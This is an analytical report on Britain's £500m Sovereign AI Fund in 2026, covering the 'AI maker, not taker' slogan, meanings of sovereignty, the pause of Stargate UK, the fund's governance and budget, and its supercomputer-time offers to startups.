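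The smaller ambition was probably realistic. The UK government plan noted that developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and forecast similar growth by 2029. A budget of £125m a year could not enable a new British company to keep up with that growth, but it could help specialised companies in fields such as drug discovery, materials or chips, where a smaller firm can still lead. Even if all the fund's investments succeeded, British users would still rely on foreign developers for general-purpose models.

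## April 2026: the launch and the case for being an "AI maker, not an AI taker"

At the launch, Kendall called the fund one of the most important things the government would do, adding "go big or go home". By that evening the fund had invested in two companies, Callosum and Ineffable Intelligence. Ministers announced the investment in Ineffable, the company of David Silver, a leading scientist from the AI laboratory DeepMind, on 27 April. The fund had also signed five agreements giving it a right of first refusal on companies' next funding rounds, and it was discussing supercomputer time with about 30 more firms. Wise, its chair, had told Kendall that the team had done in weeks what some venture funds would be proud to do in a year.

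Kendall emphasised this speed, contrasting it with the roughly eight years that the Online Safety Act had taken. Investing quickly does not ensure that the fund chooses the right companies. In the UK government press release, Reeves used Clifford's language again, promising to support "strategic national champions", although the fund's stakes are usually worth £10m at most.

### Where the slogan came from

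Kendall's main line was that Britain "must be an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The phrase seems to have entered government language with Clifford's plan of January 2025, which gave ministers three tasks: to invest in computing, data and skills, to push the use of AI across the economy, and to make the UK "an AI maker, not an AI taker". A government press release about the plan used a variant, "a changemaker rather than a change-taker", which did not catch on.

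The slogan next appeared in September 2025, when OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, announced Stargate UK, a project to run its models in British data centres. The London Weekly's *North East England to become AI powerhouse with billions in investment* quotes a UK-based company as saying that it was showing how "we can be makers, not takers". The models and chips, however, were both to come from American companies.

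Adding "just" to Clifford's original wording weakens the claim. The original implies that a country buying most of its AI abroad has failed, while under the new version Britain can keep doing so as long as it also makes something of its own. Britain arguably met that standard before the fund existed, since Wayve was already selling driving systems to foreign carmakers. The softer slogan is more realistic, but it leaves unclear how much Britain would need to make.

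### Four premises and a conclusion

Kendall gave the fullest version of the government's case twelve days after the launch, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. Together with the launch speech and press release, it amounts to this:

1. AI will largely determine how rich and how secure a country is.
2. A few foreign companies control most of it, which gives others leverage over Britain.
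3. Britain has the talent to build important AI companies, but it tends to lose them as they grow.
4. Early support from the state would keep more of them in Britain.
5. Therefore the state should invest in British AI companies while they are young.

The importance of AI, which critics of the fund rarely dispute, is as much a reason to use AI as to make it. In January, Kendall called AI "the engine of economic power and of hard power" (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026), and in April she said the abilities of AI models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. She also compared AI to the railways, but countries gained from railways mainly by running trains, regardless of who had built the locomotives.

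Kendall said five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. The largest owners of AI chips are American, so Britain depends on the US government as well as on the companies. A company that cut off a customer would lose money and might lose the customer to a rival, whereas the US government could restrict all of its companies at once. In UKTN's *UK’s sovereign AI fund is needed to avoid Trump-era mayhem* (2026), Calum Chace, co-founder of the British AI startup Conscium, supported the fund on similar grounds because he worried about Britain's reliance on American capital under a volatile administration. As a founder, he also belongs to the group the fund is meant to help.

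The claim that Britain loses its companies is partly true. The shortage of British money is clearest in later funding rounds, and some founders leave mainly to find customers. Sovereign AI names DeepMind and the chip designer Arm as Britain's great successes, but regrets that companies have too often had to raise money abroad. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and the Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, though DeepMind and Arm still do much of their research in Britain, which has kept many of the jobs.

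The weakest part of the case is the claim that early support will keep companies in Britain, for which Kendall offered little evidence. A startup can take £5m from the state in its first year and still move to California when it needs £100m. Kendall responded that the British Business Bank, with £2bn to invest, would support companies at the next stage. If so, the bank's money may do more to keep them in Britain than the fund's.

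Keeping AI companies in Britain also does not necessarily reduce foreign leverage over the country. A British company that uses AI to design enzymes can't help a hospital that loses access to an American language model. Kendall tried to address this problem. She argued that Britain should become a "keystone" of the world's technology, an "indispensable partner". On this view, Britain can remain dependent on other countries if they also depend on it, because they would then hesitate to cut it off. This would require companies as widely relied on as Arm, whose designs are the basis for processors in almost every smartphone.

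Few startups will be that hard to replace. Kendall also said that 5% of the AI chip market would bring Britain $50bn in revenue in the early 2030s. That share would make the country richer but give it little leverage if buyers could get similar chips elsewhere.

### What "sovereignty" could mean

In March 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked ministers what "minimum capability" in AI Britain needed, and whether the government was willing to share leadership, and perhaps sovereignty, with allies (Onwurah, 2026). Narayan (2026) replied the day before the launch that the subject was "complex and multifaceted" and offered to discuss it further. In July the House of Lords Library concluded that the UK had no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty, though it was building its abilities in areas such as AI.

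People in this debate use the word in at least four ways, and a minority shareholding suits some of them better than others.

| Meaning of sovereignty | What it requires | What a minority shareholding adds |
|---|---|---|
| Owning companies | British shareholders with control | A small part of the ownership, without control |
| Hosting computers | Data centres on British soil | Almost nothing |
| Controlling supply at chosen points | A company in Britain that foreigners cannot easily replace | Some help, if the company succeeds and stays |
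| Being able to switch supplier | Several suppliers and low costs of changing | Some help, if it creates a supplier that would not otherwise exist |

A stake of a few per cent leaves the decisions to the founders and the other investors, some of them American, even though the term "national champions" suggests ownership.

OpenAI offered hosting with Stargate UK. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) described its purpose as running the company's models on British computers for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance and national security. Keeping data in Britain puts it within reach of British courts, but under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can still demand data from American companies that store it abroad. Onwurah asked whether ministers had discussed this law with Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir. The state's own supercomputers avoid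 that problem, though Isambard-AI still runs on American chips.

The fund mostly uses "sovereignty" to mean control at chosen points. It wants a "sovereign edge" in fields where Britain is strong, and rejects a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry because a wall could shut out foreign breakthroughs. The fund also says on its website that Britain need not build every model, because it can "define the conditions under which models are trusted". Setting those conditions is mostly a job for regulators and the AI Security Institute. Owning shares in a company that tests models would not give Britain the power to set the rules.

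The ability to switch suppliers matters most if one fails or a government intervenes. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Technology sovereignty*, an MP suggested that sovereign technology is whatever "a foreign power could not switch off". The MP cited the International Criminal Court, which had reportedly lost access to Microsoft services after American sanctions. Microsoft has denied that it stopped serving the court. Having five suppliers would protect a British hospital from a dispute with one of them, but not from a US government order if all five were American.

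Two of the companies from the launch could help here. Callosum's software could make it easier to replace one maker's chips with another's. Doubleword helps organisations run AI models on computers they control, so they don't have to rely on a foreign cloud service. Both products would be just as useful to British customers if the state owned no shares in the companies. The state's money therefore makes Britain more sovereign in this sense only if the products would otherwise have come later or not at all.

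### OpenAI pauses Stargate UK

On 9 April, a week before the launch, OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It had announced the project with the American chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre builder, during President Trump's state visit. The main site was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in one of the government's AI Growth Zones.

OpenAI had committed to very little. It had said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, with the potential for 31,000 over time, but the UK government's announcement said the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs". When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, nobody was building new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park or had applied for permission to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

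OpenAI blamed the cost of energy and regulation. Industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the US, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). If power cost 20p per kilowatt-hour in Britain and 5p in the US, electricity for a data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would cost £175m in Britain and £44m in the US. The £131m difference is slightly more than the Sovereign AI Fund's average annual budget. Developers also wait three to eight years for a grid connection, though they can build the data centre in two.

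The complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. The government had planned to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, but musicians and publishers objected, and in late March it shelved the idea. Copyright is a less convincing reason, because Stargate UK was meant to run models that OpenAI had already trained. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called it "laughable", given that the rest of Europe has similar copyright disputes.

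In *AI Growth Zones* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Narayan said that neither energy prices nor the regulatory environment had changed since the government announced the growth zone. That is fair on energy, since OpenAI knew in September that British power was expensive. It is less fair on copyright, because although the law was the same, OpenAI had lost the prospect of a more favourable one.

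OpenAI's own finances probably played a part. The company was cutting back its spending plans before an expected stock market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reported that OpenAI had also decided not to expand its main Stargate site in Texas. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told Computer Weekly that the pause might also be a way to press ministers for more support. But construction of other data centres in the US continued, so Britain's high costs may well have affected which projects OpenAI chose to delay.

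Ministers pointed to better news. Narayan said Cobalt Park was talking to other possible customers. In *Capital Investment* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd cited OpenAI's plans for a larger permanent office in London. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* reported that OpenAI also said it would keep its agreement to help bring AI into British public services. Public services could therefore keep adopting OpenAI's models, but without the computers in Britain that were meant to make this more sovereign.

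The project was still on hold in July, when the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project. An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard on the land meant for a supercomputer (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

In October, Microsoft ended its contract for a £2bn data centre that Nscale was planning at Loughton in Essex, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). The government had said in January 2025 that Loughton would be the country's largest "sovereign AI data centre" by 2026, but the site may not get a grid connection until the 2030s. Nscale remains committed to the site, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*.

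The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption then examined the £20bn of investment that ministers had said the north-east growth zone could attract. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a newsletter whose author advised on the group's report, the figure was an estimate of what it would cost to make use of the site's electricity supply, and nobody had committed the money. In November the growth minister said that data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

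None of this directly harmed the Sovereign AI Fund, because it does not pay for large data centres and its startups use supercomputers that are already running. If anything, the pause helped Kendall's argument, because Britain had counted an American company's tentative plan as part of its own sovereign capacity. But the pause also exposed a problem that buying shares cannot solve. A startup that outgrows its free supercomputer time will have to pay for computing, and high British electricity prices give it a reason to buy that computing abroad.

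### Is £500m enough?

The most common objection to the fund is its size. £500m was about $675m at the October 2026 exchange rate. The table compares this with figures from The Next Web, the law firm CMS, IBTimes UK and Kendall's London Tech Week speech.

| Investment or funding round | Amount | Multiple of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's funding round, March 2026 | $122bn | 180 |
| Microsoft's planned AI infrastructure, next few years | over $100bn | about 150 |
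| Oracle's data centre construction programme | $50bn | 74 |
| Microsoft's announced investment in the UK | $30bn | 44 |
| Ineffable Intelligence's seed round | $1.1bn | 1.6 |

Microsoft and Oracle are spending mostly on buildings and chips, which the fund does not buy, so their figures show how expensive the industry is rather than how much a startup investor needs. The fairest comparison is probably with Ineffable, a British startup the fund has backed, whose first funding round was larger than the fund's whole budget. According to an article on longform.social, £500m would buy about 5% of Mistral, the French developer that markets itself as an alternative to American and Chinese AI.

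The EU's €200bn figure for its InvestAI programme can be misleading because it is a target that includes private money. Canada has set aside nearly C$1bn for AI computing and commercialisation, which is close to the size of the British fund.

The fund lists whether £500m is enough among its *Frequently asked questions*. In its May 2026 strategy post, it replied that it would concentrate its money in fields where Britain could win rather than try to outspend larger economies. This is a reasonable answer for specialised companies, because an early investment of £5m can matter a great deal to a team of ten people, regardless of how much Microsoft spends on data centres.

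It is less clear that the fund is concentrating its resources. The same post lists five fields: medical research, efficient computing, AI for science, "next gen" models, and AI governance and safety. An even split would give each field £100m, or £25m a year. Next-generation models are the most expensive of the five, and £25m is about 3% of what Ineffable raised in one round.

The fund also hopes to attract private money. If it supplied a tenth of every funding round it joined, other investors would put in £4.5bn alongside its £500m, though some of them would have invested anyway.

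### Sales abroad and bad choices

Travers Smith doubts that the fund will be enough to keep British founders in the UK, because British capital is scarce at the growth stage and the fund invests mainly at earlier stages. Its small stakes also give it too few votes to stop a later sale.

Kendall replies that the fund gives founders reasons to stay by offering them more than money. Fast visas and free computing may well influence where a team of ten people settles, but they will matter less to a company with 500 staff and an American buyer. For such cases, ministers have a stronger power under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block the takeover of a sensitive AI company on security grounds even if the government owns none of its shares. But they cannot use the Act to make a company expand in Britain if it would rather do so in America.

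*Code Dependency* (2026), by Eleanor Shearer and Matt Davies, criticises the government's AI policy from the left. It argues that Labour's approach risks strengthening the technology monopolies, and it calls for forms of ownership that serve the public. The criticism is of the policy in general, but it also applies to a fund that buys ordinary shares on market terms, because if its companies succeed, they will be free to sell themselves to the large firms that Britain is trying to depend on less.

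Travers Smith also points out that choosing companies directly carries a different risk from investing through private funds, and doubts that a government can move as fast as early investing demands. The longform.social article cites the National Enterprise Board, a 1970s state investor with a poor record in technology. In 1978 the Board set up Inmos, a chipmaker known for an early processor designed for parallel computing. The government sold its majority stake to the British company Thorn EMI in 1984, and Thorn EMI sold Inmos to the Franco-Italian firm SGS-Thomson in 1989. Even a majority state stake did not keep Inmos in British ownership once the government and then Thorn EMI had chosen to sell.

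The government answers that this time professional investors choose the companies and private investors put in money alongside the state. The private investors are the better safeguard, because they lose their own money if they are wrong. Some risk remains, because even good venture investors are poor at predicting which of their companies will succeed. Private investors also have no reason to care whether a company makes Britain less dependent. The state has to judge that itself, and a good record in venture capital does little to prepare someone for it.

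### Would allies or wider use do more?

Some critics think the aim itself is mistaken. George Tziahanas of Archive360, a company that manages data for regulated businesses, called the fund "smart" in IT Brief UK's *UK launches GBP £500m sovereign AI fund amid doubts* (2026) but warned against trying to build a complete domestic supply chain. He argued that Britain would fall behind the US and China, and would do better to ensure its companies can use several AI tools instead of being tied to one. The House of Lords Library reports a similar view among people who consider full digital sovereignty unrealistic and prefer international cooperation and open technology.

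Kendall agrees with most of this. She rejected self-sufficiency in April and proposed that "middle power" countries invest together in the parts of the AI industry where they share an advantage. So far the alliances have much less money behind them than the fund does. One of her examples was a £6m quantum project with Germany.

Tziahanas's advice also depends on there being alternatives to switch to, and someone has to pay for those. Britain could rely on French or Canadian ones, or on open models that anyone can download and run, which would probably cost less than building its own. But it would then have to trust its allies to keep supplying it and developers to keep releasing good models for free.

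Tarek Nseir of the consultancy Valliance thinks using AI matters more than making it. He told IT Brief UK that British companies' heavy reliance on American technology was "far from a bad thing", and that the pursuit of independence was distracting from getting AI into ordinary businesses. Only about one in six British firms has adopted AI in its core operations, according to industry figures in the same article. Valliance would gain from more adoption, and Archive360 from companies using many AI tools, but neither argument depends on these commercial interests.

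Nseir has a strong case on prosperity. Britain's annual output is about £3tn, so if wider use of AI raised it by 0.1%, the country would gain £3bn every year, six times the fund's entire budget. Narayan replied, in evidence to UK Parliament, that "the bulk of our focus" had been on adoption. The government can also support both AI makers and adoption, since £500m over four years is too little to slow adoption elsewhere.

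Nseir's argument does less to address Kendall's worry about security. The more hospitals, banks and government departments rely on American models, the more damage losing access would do. Successful adoption would therefore give Britain more reason to pay for alternatives, though buying them from several countries might be better than trying to make them all at home.

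## April 2026: how the fund decides, invests and answers to Parliament

At the launch, James Wise responded to some venture investors' predictions that a state fund would be slow and bureaucratic. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reported his account of a deal from the previous week. He said his team met a company's founders on Monday, did due diligence (checks on the business and its legal position) on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and took the founders out to celebrate on Thursday.

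Wise did not name the company. After the fund decides to invest, lawyers still have to settle the terms and the company has to issue the shares before it receives any money, which often takes weeks. The fund can also decide faster if another investor has already examined the company and proposed a price. Even so, it would struggle to decide in three days if every deal needed a minister's signature.

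### Who approves an investment

Narayan described the process in written answers to Parliament on 22 May. An investment goes through four stages:

1. The fund's investment team meets the founders and carries out due diligence.
2. An Investment Committee, chaired by the fund's managing partner, decides whether to invest.
3. British Technology Investments (BTI), a company the government owns, makes the investment.
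4. The committee reports each month to BTI's board and to a Strategy Board, which oversees the whole programme.

BTI's board gives the committee its authority and may decide exceptional cases itself. The board need not hear of most deals until the next monthly report. This saves time, but the board can question most decisions only after the committee has made them.

BTI dates from September 2019, according to Companies House's *British Technology Investments Limited*, and it already invested through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (UK government's *British Technology Investments Ltd*). Using it meant the department did not have to create a new company. Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Unit* (2025) records that, as late as September 2025, ministers still planned for the Sovereign AI Unit to invest through the British Business Bank instead.

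However, BTI was small for the job. It had net assets of £41.75m in March 2024 and fewer than ten employees, according to Endole's *British Technology Investments Limited*. In July 2026 its parent department still cited it as an example of a public body with "minimal funding".

Narayan said the committee could approve investments up to "a set limit" but gave no figure. The limit is probably close to £10m, because the committee is meant to make the vast majority of decisions and the fund advertises investments of up to £10m with "delegated authority to match the speed of the market". A much lower limit would send many ordinary deals to BTI's board.

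### How this fits the Treasury's rules

The Treasury lets each department commit money up to certain limits without asking permission. According to DSIT's accounting officer system statement (2026), the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, delegates part of this authority to senior officials and to public bodies such as BTI. A public body's limits have to fit within the department's own, and any commitment above the department's limits needs the Treasury's consent.

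A very large investment would therefore go from the committee to BTI's board, then to the department and the Treasury. In those answers, Narayan confirmed only the first of these steps and did not say whether size alone makes a case exceptional.

The department also checks whole programmes. It classes a project as major if the total cost is at least £100m for one it manages itself, or £500m for one managed by a public body. The fund qualifies either way, so officials should examine its business case as a whole, but a single £5m investment is far too small to qualify. This is a sensible way to fit venture investing into government, because the Treasury and the department can agree the budget and acceptable risk in advance and leave the choice of companies to the committee.

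Parliament has no vote on individual investments. It can question ministers about the fund's mission and budget, and the permanent secretary is personally accountable to it for the department's proper spending and value for money. The National Audit Office can also investigate. Because a single failed investment is weak evidence of a bad decision, both bodies will have to judge the portfolio as a whole.

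They may also have to wait for the figures. BTI filed its accounts for the year to March 2024 on 27 December 2024. On the same timetable, its first accounts covering a full year of Sovereign AI investments would appear around December 2027, 20 months after the launch. The department's accounts should come sooner, since those for 2025-26 came out in July 2026. Neither has to show what the fund paid for each stake, and the government treats those sums as commercially sensitive.

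### Stages, sectors and price

The fund invests from pre-seed, when a startup may not yet have a product, to the growth stage. Tech.eu reported at the launch that the fund usually invested at seed or Series A. The fund can lead a round, negotiating the price and main terms, or join one led by another investor.

Wise said the fund backs companies it considers national priorities, but that they must also have "the potential to be a huge commercial success". A company that would make Britain safer but could never grow large would not qualify, and might be better suited to a grant or a government contract.

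The five priority sectors are broad and mainly exclude companies that apply existing models to ordinary business tasks. The examples on Sovereign AI's home page range from chips that compute with light to new designs for AI models, automated laboratories and tools for testing AI systems. Most startups doing ambitious technical work in AI could fit one of the five sectors, so the committee has a lot of freedom in choosing investments.

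The fund promises to invest on market terms, meaning the price and rights a private investor would accept. It does so partly to limit the risk of driving private investors away by overpaying, and partly because investments on these terms do not normally count as subsidies in law. Market terms are easiest to demonstrate when another investor leads the round, because that investor has set the price with its own money. If the fund leads, outsiders have less evidence that the price is right.

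### £10m or £20m?

The fund's website has shown two different maximums for an investment. At the launch it offered up to £20m, according to 150sec, and Boardwave, a network for software executives, gave its members the same figure. But Tech.eu's report from the launch event gave a range of £5m to £10m.

Later that month, DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* put typical investments at around £1m to £10m. The fund's May strategy post said up to £10m, and Sovereign AI's *Our mission* gave £1m to £10m in August. By October the home page also gave that range, although its hidden description for search engines still said £20m. The £1m to £10m range has therefore applied since at least 27 April 2026, and the £20m figure is an outdated one from the launch.

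The £10m maximum is not a strict cap, because DSIT called the range typical and said "every company's circumstances will be different". Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* repeated a Telegraph story that the fund was putting far more, "hundreds of millions of pounds", into the chip designer Fractile, in a round of about $700m that valued the company at $6.5bn (£4.8bn).

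The fund invested in Fractile alongside the British Business Bank, as the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced on 11 November. But the reported sum is doubtful, because even £200m would have been 40% of the fund's original budget, and the figure may describe the whole round. A £10m investment at that valuation would have bought about 0.2% of the company.

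### What ties a company to Britain

The fund's published requirements for a company's UK presence depend on the type of support. Startups that want supercomputer time must show "substantive" AI research and development in the UK, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. Companies bidding for the fund's research contracts must be registered in the UK and build their AI there. The fund reimburses visa costs only for research jobs based in the UK.

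These tests concern where a company does its work more than who owns it. Odyssey, one of the first startups to receive supercomputer time, has a British research team but also operates in California. The offer to pay legal fees for startups that "flip" to become UK companies implies that a company registered abroad can approach the fund.

Ministers have been vaguer about what happens after the fund buys shares. In Lords questions on 1 June, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer asked how the government would keep the headquarters of growing companies in Britain. The minister agreed this was a problem and said the government aimed to make the UK the best place to "start, to scale and to stay". She pointed to public computing, government contracts and AI Growth Zones, but did not mention any condition in the fund's investment contracts.

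A company that moves abroad does not normally have to return its investors' money. Unless its contract with the company provides otherwise, the fund would keep its shares, and taxpayers would still profit if the company did well. But the UK would lose some of the jobs, tax revenue and influence over the technology that were the reason for creating a state fund.

The fund could ask for stronger protection, such as a contract requiring the company to buy back the fund's shares if it moved its headquarters, or giving the fund a veto over the move. But a founder with several offers could refuse these terms, and later investors might pay less for a company that an American buyer could not easily relocate. Private investors have little reason to demand such conditions, so the more closely the fund follows market terms, the less it can do to keep a company in Britain.

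### How much of the £500m can buy shares

Only part of the £500m was ever meant for investment. In June, Narayan described it as covering shares, access to public computing, research funding and routes to government contracts. In its launch press release, the UK government mentioned a "£282 million offer" for research and development. That offer seems likely to come out of the £500m, which would leave £218m for shares and everything else.

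The fund's grants for datasets and laboratory equipment could reach £160m, and its research contracts could reach £100m. Together, these two schemes could total £260m and probably account for most of the £282m. If the contracts are separate from the £282m but still come out of the £500m, only £118m would remain.

Supercomputer time further reduces the money available for shares. The Treasury paid for the machines separately, but the value of the startups' time on them counts towards the £500m, according to the Guardian's *Liz Kendall Urges UK Public to Embrace AI as Government Makes First £500m Fund Investment*. The free computing offered at launch was therefore part of the fund's budget. The government expected to award time worth "tens of millions of pounds" in the first year. If that came to £30m, the money for shares would fall from £218m to £188m, before counting any computing time awarded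 in later years.

With the full £218m, the fund could make 43 investments of £5m, close to its plan, reported by 150sec, to invest directly in 40 to 50 companies. But that would leave only £3m for later rounds. In the earlier example, the fund bought 10% of a company for £5m and had to spend another £5.5m to keep its 10% through two more rounds. The table uses the same figures.

| First investments of £5m | Total cost | Left from £218m | Companies in which it could keep its full stake for two more rounds |
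|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | £215m | £3m | 0 |
| 30 | £150m | £68m | 12 |
| 20 | £100m | £118m | 20 |

If computing took £30m, a fund that had backed 30 companies could maintain its stake in only six of them. The fund therefore has to choose between backing many companies and keeping a meaningful share of the few that succeed.

The fund expects others to pay for most of the later rounds. Wise said the founders it backs would have "a hotline to the British Business Bank" and introductions to leading private investors. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* points to an Innovate UK programme in which £100m of public grants led to over £1.25bn of private investment. At the same ratio, £218m would attract about £2.7bn. That forecast would be optimistic, because some of the companies in the Innovate UK programme would have raised private money without a grant.

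If other investors fund these companies' growth, the fund will have succeeded in attracting private capital. But taxpayers will own a shrinking share of each company, and much of the new money may come from abroad.

### What a right of first refusal is worth

In return for some of its free computing, the fund asks for a right of first refusal on the recipient's next funding round. Kendall said the fund had signed five such agreements by the launch, including with companies working on Alzheimer's disease, defence and AI agents. Several of the six startups that received supercomputer time work in those areas. If all five agreements were with startups in that group, one of the six got its computing without granting the right.

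Suppose a startup receives 1 million GPU hours that would have cost £2m to rent. A year later, a private investor offers to buy £20m of new shares at a pre-money valuation of £80m. The investor would own 20% of a company worth £100m after the round.

The startup has to offer the investment to the fund first. Suppose its contract allows the fund to take up to a quarter of the round on the same terms as the private investor. The fund can pay £5m for 5% of the company, leaving £15m of shares for the private investor. If a buyer later pays £300m for the company, and there have been no further funding rounds, the fund receives £15m. If the fund declines to invest, it owns no shares in the startup, which has still had £2m of free computing.

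The right gives the fund a place in the round but no discount. A fixed-price option would be worth much more. If the fund could spend £5m on shares at the price from a year earlier, when the company was worth £40m, the shares would immediately be worth £10m. The government has called its rights "investment options" but mentioned no fixed price in either the launch press release or Kendall's speech.

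The press release overstated the rights when it said they would ensure that "the public captures value" from its computing. In the example, the fund makes a profit of £10m, but only by risking another £5m that it could have invested elsewhere. To pay for the computing, the investment would have to make £2m more than the fund's next best use of the money. The right is most valuable when too many investors want to join a round, because the fund might not otherwise get in. When a company struggles to raise money, the fund could probably invest without it.

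By then the fund may know more about the company than other investors do, because it will have assessed the company's technology before awarding the computing and may have seen the results. This should help the fund decide when to use its right to invest, but it is also one reason other investors might dislike the arrangement. A private investor could spend weeks studying the company and then lose a quarter of the deal if the fund decides to invest. If the fund declines, the investor may worry that it has seen a problem.

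Founders could object for the same reason, since a refusal by the state might put off other investors. They may also have to wait for the fund's answer before closing the round. If the private investor insists on the full £20m, the company could make room for the fund by selling £25m of shares, but existing shareholders would give up 23.8% of the company instead of 20%. How much these problems matter will depend on how long each contract gives the fund to decide and how much of the round it can take.

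Exercising the rights will also draw on the budget. Five investments of £10m would cost £50m, nearly a quarter of the £218m. According to Boardwave, the fund may ask for the same right when it buys shares. That would give it more opportunities to invest later without adding to its budget.

### Speed and independence in practice

The fund had made five equity investments by 3 August, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. It made two by the evening of the launch and three in the next three and a half months. At that later rate of about ten a year, it would reach about 40 by March 2030, when the original four-year budget ends.

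This is a respectable pace for a new investor, and it counters the prediction that the state would be too slow. But it is less exceptional than Wise implied when he claimed the team had done a year's work in weeks. He had been chair for almost five months by the launch, so the team had time to look for companies before it could spend the money.

In November, Sovereign AI's *The Investment Team* listed only four people, including Wise. If the fund reaches 40 companies without hiring more investors, each of them will look after about ten while also searching for new deals.

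Kendall's claim of political independence is fairly convincing for individual investments, because ministers do not approve them. But the process is still inside government. The managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, is a civil servant, as was at least one of BTI's directors in November 2025. Ministers also decide the fund's budget and announce its investments. DSIT published the Ineffable deal in the same week that Kendall gave a speech on sovereign AI. If the fund's managers want more money, they have some reason to choose companies that ministers will enjoy announcing, even if nobody tells them to. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision.

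The committee may be less independent of the people who propose the deals. According to the job description in Sovereign AI's *Managing Partner*, Ashman's job is to lead the work of finding companies, evaluating them and completing each deal. Ashman also chairs the committee that approves the deals, but steps aside when there is a conflict of interest. Partners in private venture firms often vote on their own deals too, but they usually have some of their own money at risk. In this fund, taxpayers bear any losses and keep any profits, according to Anglofuturism's *James Wise this is how Britain wins*.

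The British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital Limited Direct Investment Committee* sets out the rules for a committee at its subsidiary, British Patient Capital. The committee must include two of the subsidiary's executives or their delegates, alongside independent members, some of whom must have substantial experience of direct investment in a relevant sector. By comparison, Narayan called the Sovereign AI committee independent but named only its chair. An MP had asked what part Wise would play in approving investments but was not told.

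It is also unclear who approved the first two investments. Kendall had not announced a managing partner when the fund made them, and on 22 May Narayan was still describing the committee's powers in the future tense. Someone else may have chaired the committee in the meantime, or the department may have used a different process for the first deals.

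## April to September 2026: supercomputer time, visas and grants for startups

Six of the seven startups that ministers named at the launch got supercomputer time but no investment. The fund also repays visa fees, makes grants for datasets and laboratories, and has offered to pay lawyers to turn foreign companies into British ones. The value of this help to a company ranges from very little to millions of pounds.

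### What a million GPU hours amounts to

The AI Research Resource (AIRR), which supplies the supercomputer time, opened in July 2025 and is free to researchers, smaller companies and public bodies, according to the UK government's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*. Its most powerful machine is Isambard-AI, a £225m facility in Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and each chip contains one GPU. Running every GPU nonstop for a year would provide 47.7 million GPU hours. The actual total must be lower, because parts of the machine go offline for maintenance and users' jobs never use every chip.

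The fund's maximum award, 1 million GPU hours, is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for just over seven and a half days, or 114 of its chips continuously for a year. The table lists the other ways to access AIRR in 2026, including two separate competitions, the UK government's *AI open access call* and *Cloud access call*.

| Route | Most that one project can get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
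| Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours over 3 months | First-time users from universities, companies and other UK bodies |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU hours over 3 months | Small and medium-sized UK organisations |
| Innovator (closed in January) | 150,000 GPU hours over 6 months | Research teams from universities, companies and other UK bodies |
| Open access call (closed in July) | 1.4 million GPU hours over 6 or 12 months | UK researchers and AI developers |
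| Cloud access call (closed in July) | £400,000 of credit with cloud companies | Small and medium-sized UK companies |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 1 million GPU hours | UK startups that the fund considers strategically significant |

The open access call had a higher maximum award than the fund, but companies had to pay for part of each project. For a small company developing a product, free computing could make up at most 45% of the project's cost. If it received £1m of computing, it would have to spend at least £1.2m of its own on salaries and other costs. Sovereign AI calls its own awards "fully funded" and mentions no such condition on its offer page. The fund also picks its recipients itself, whereas applicants to the open access call marked one another's proposals and the organisers could use a partial lottery to choose among the good ones.

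AI Tech Connect's *What Is the Sovereign AI Unit?* estimates that renting the same computing from a commercial cloud provider would cost a startup roughly £1m to £2m, based on typical prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip of the same generation. The estimate is rough because cloud prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, but it seems about right given what Isambard-AI cost. Spread over five years of non-stop running, £225m comes to 94p per GPU hour, excluding any electricity or staff costs not covered by that sum.

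At those prices, a startup with a pre-money valuation of £45m would have to sell a stake of 2% to 4% to pay for 1 million GPU hours. The founders keep that stake if the state provides the computing.

An award of this size is too small to train a rival to the leading chatbots. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024. That is 31 times the fund's maximum award and would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly eight months. The leading American developers now rarely publish such figures, but their 2026 models almost certainly took much more computing.

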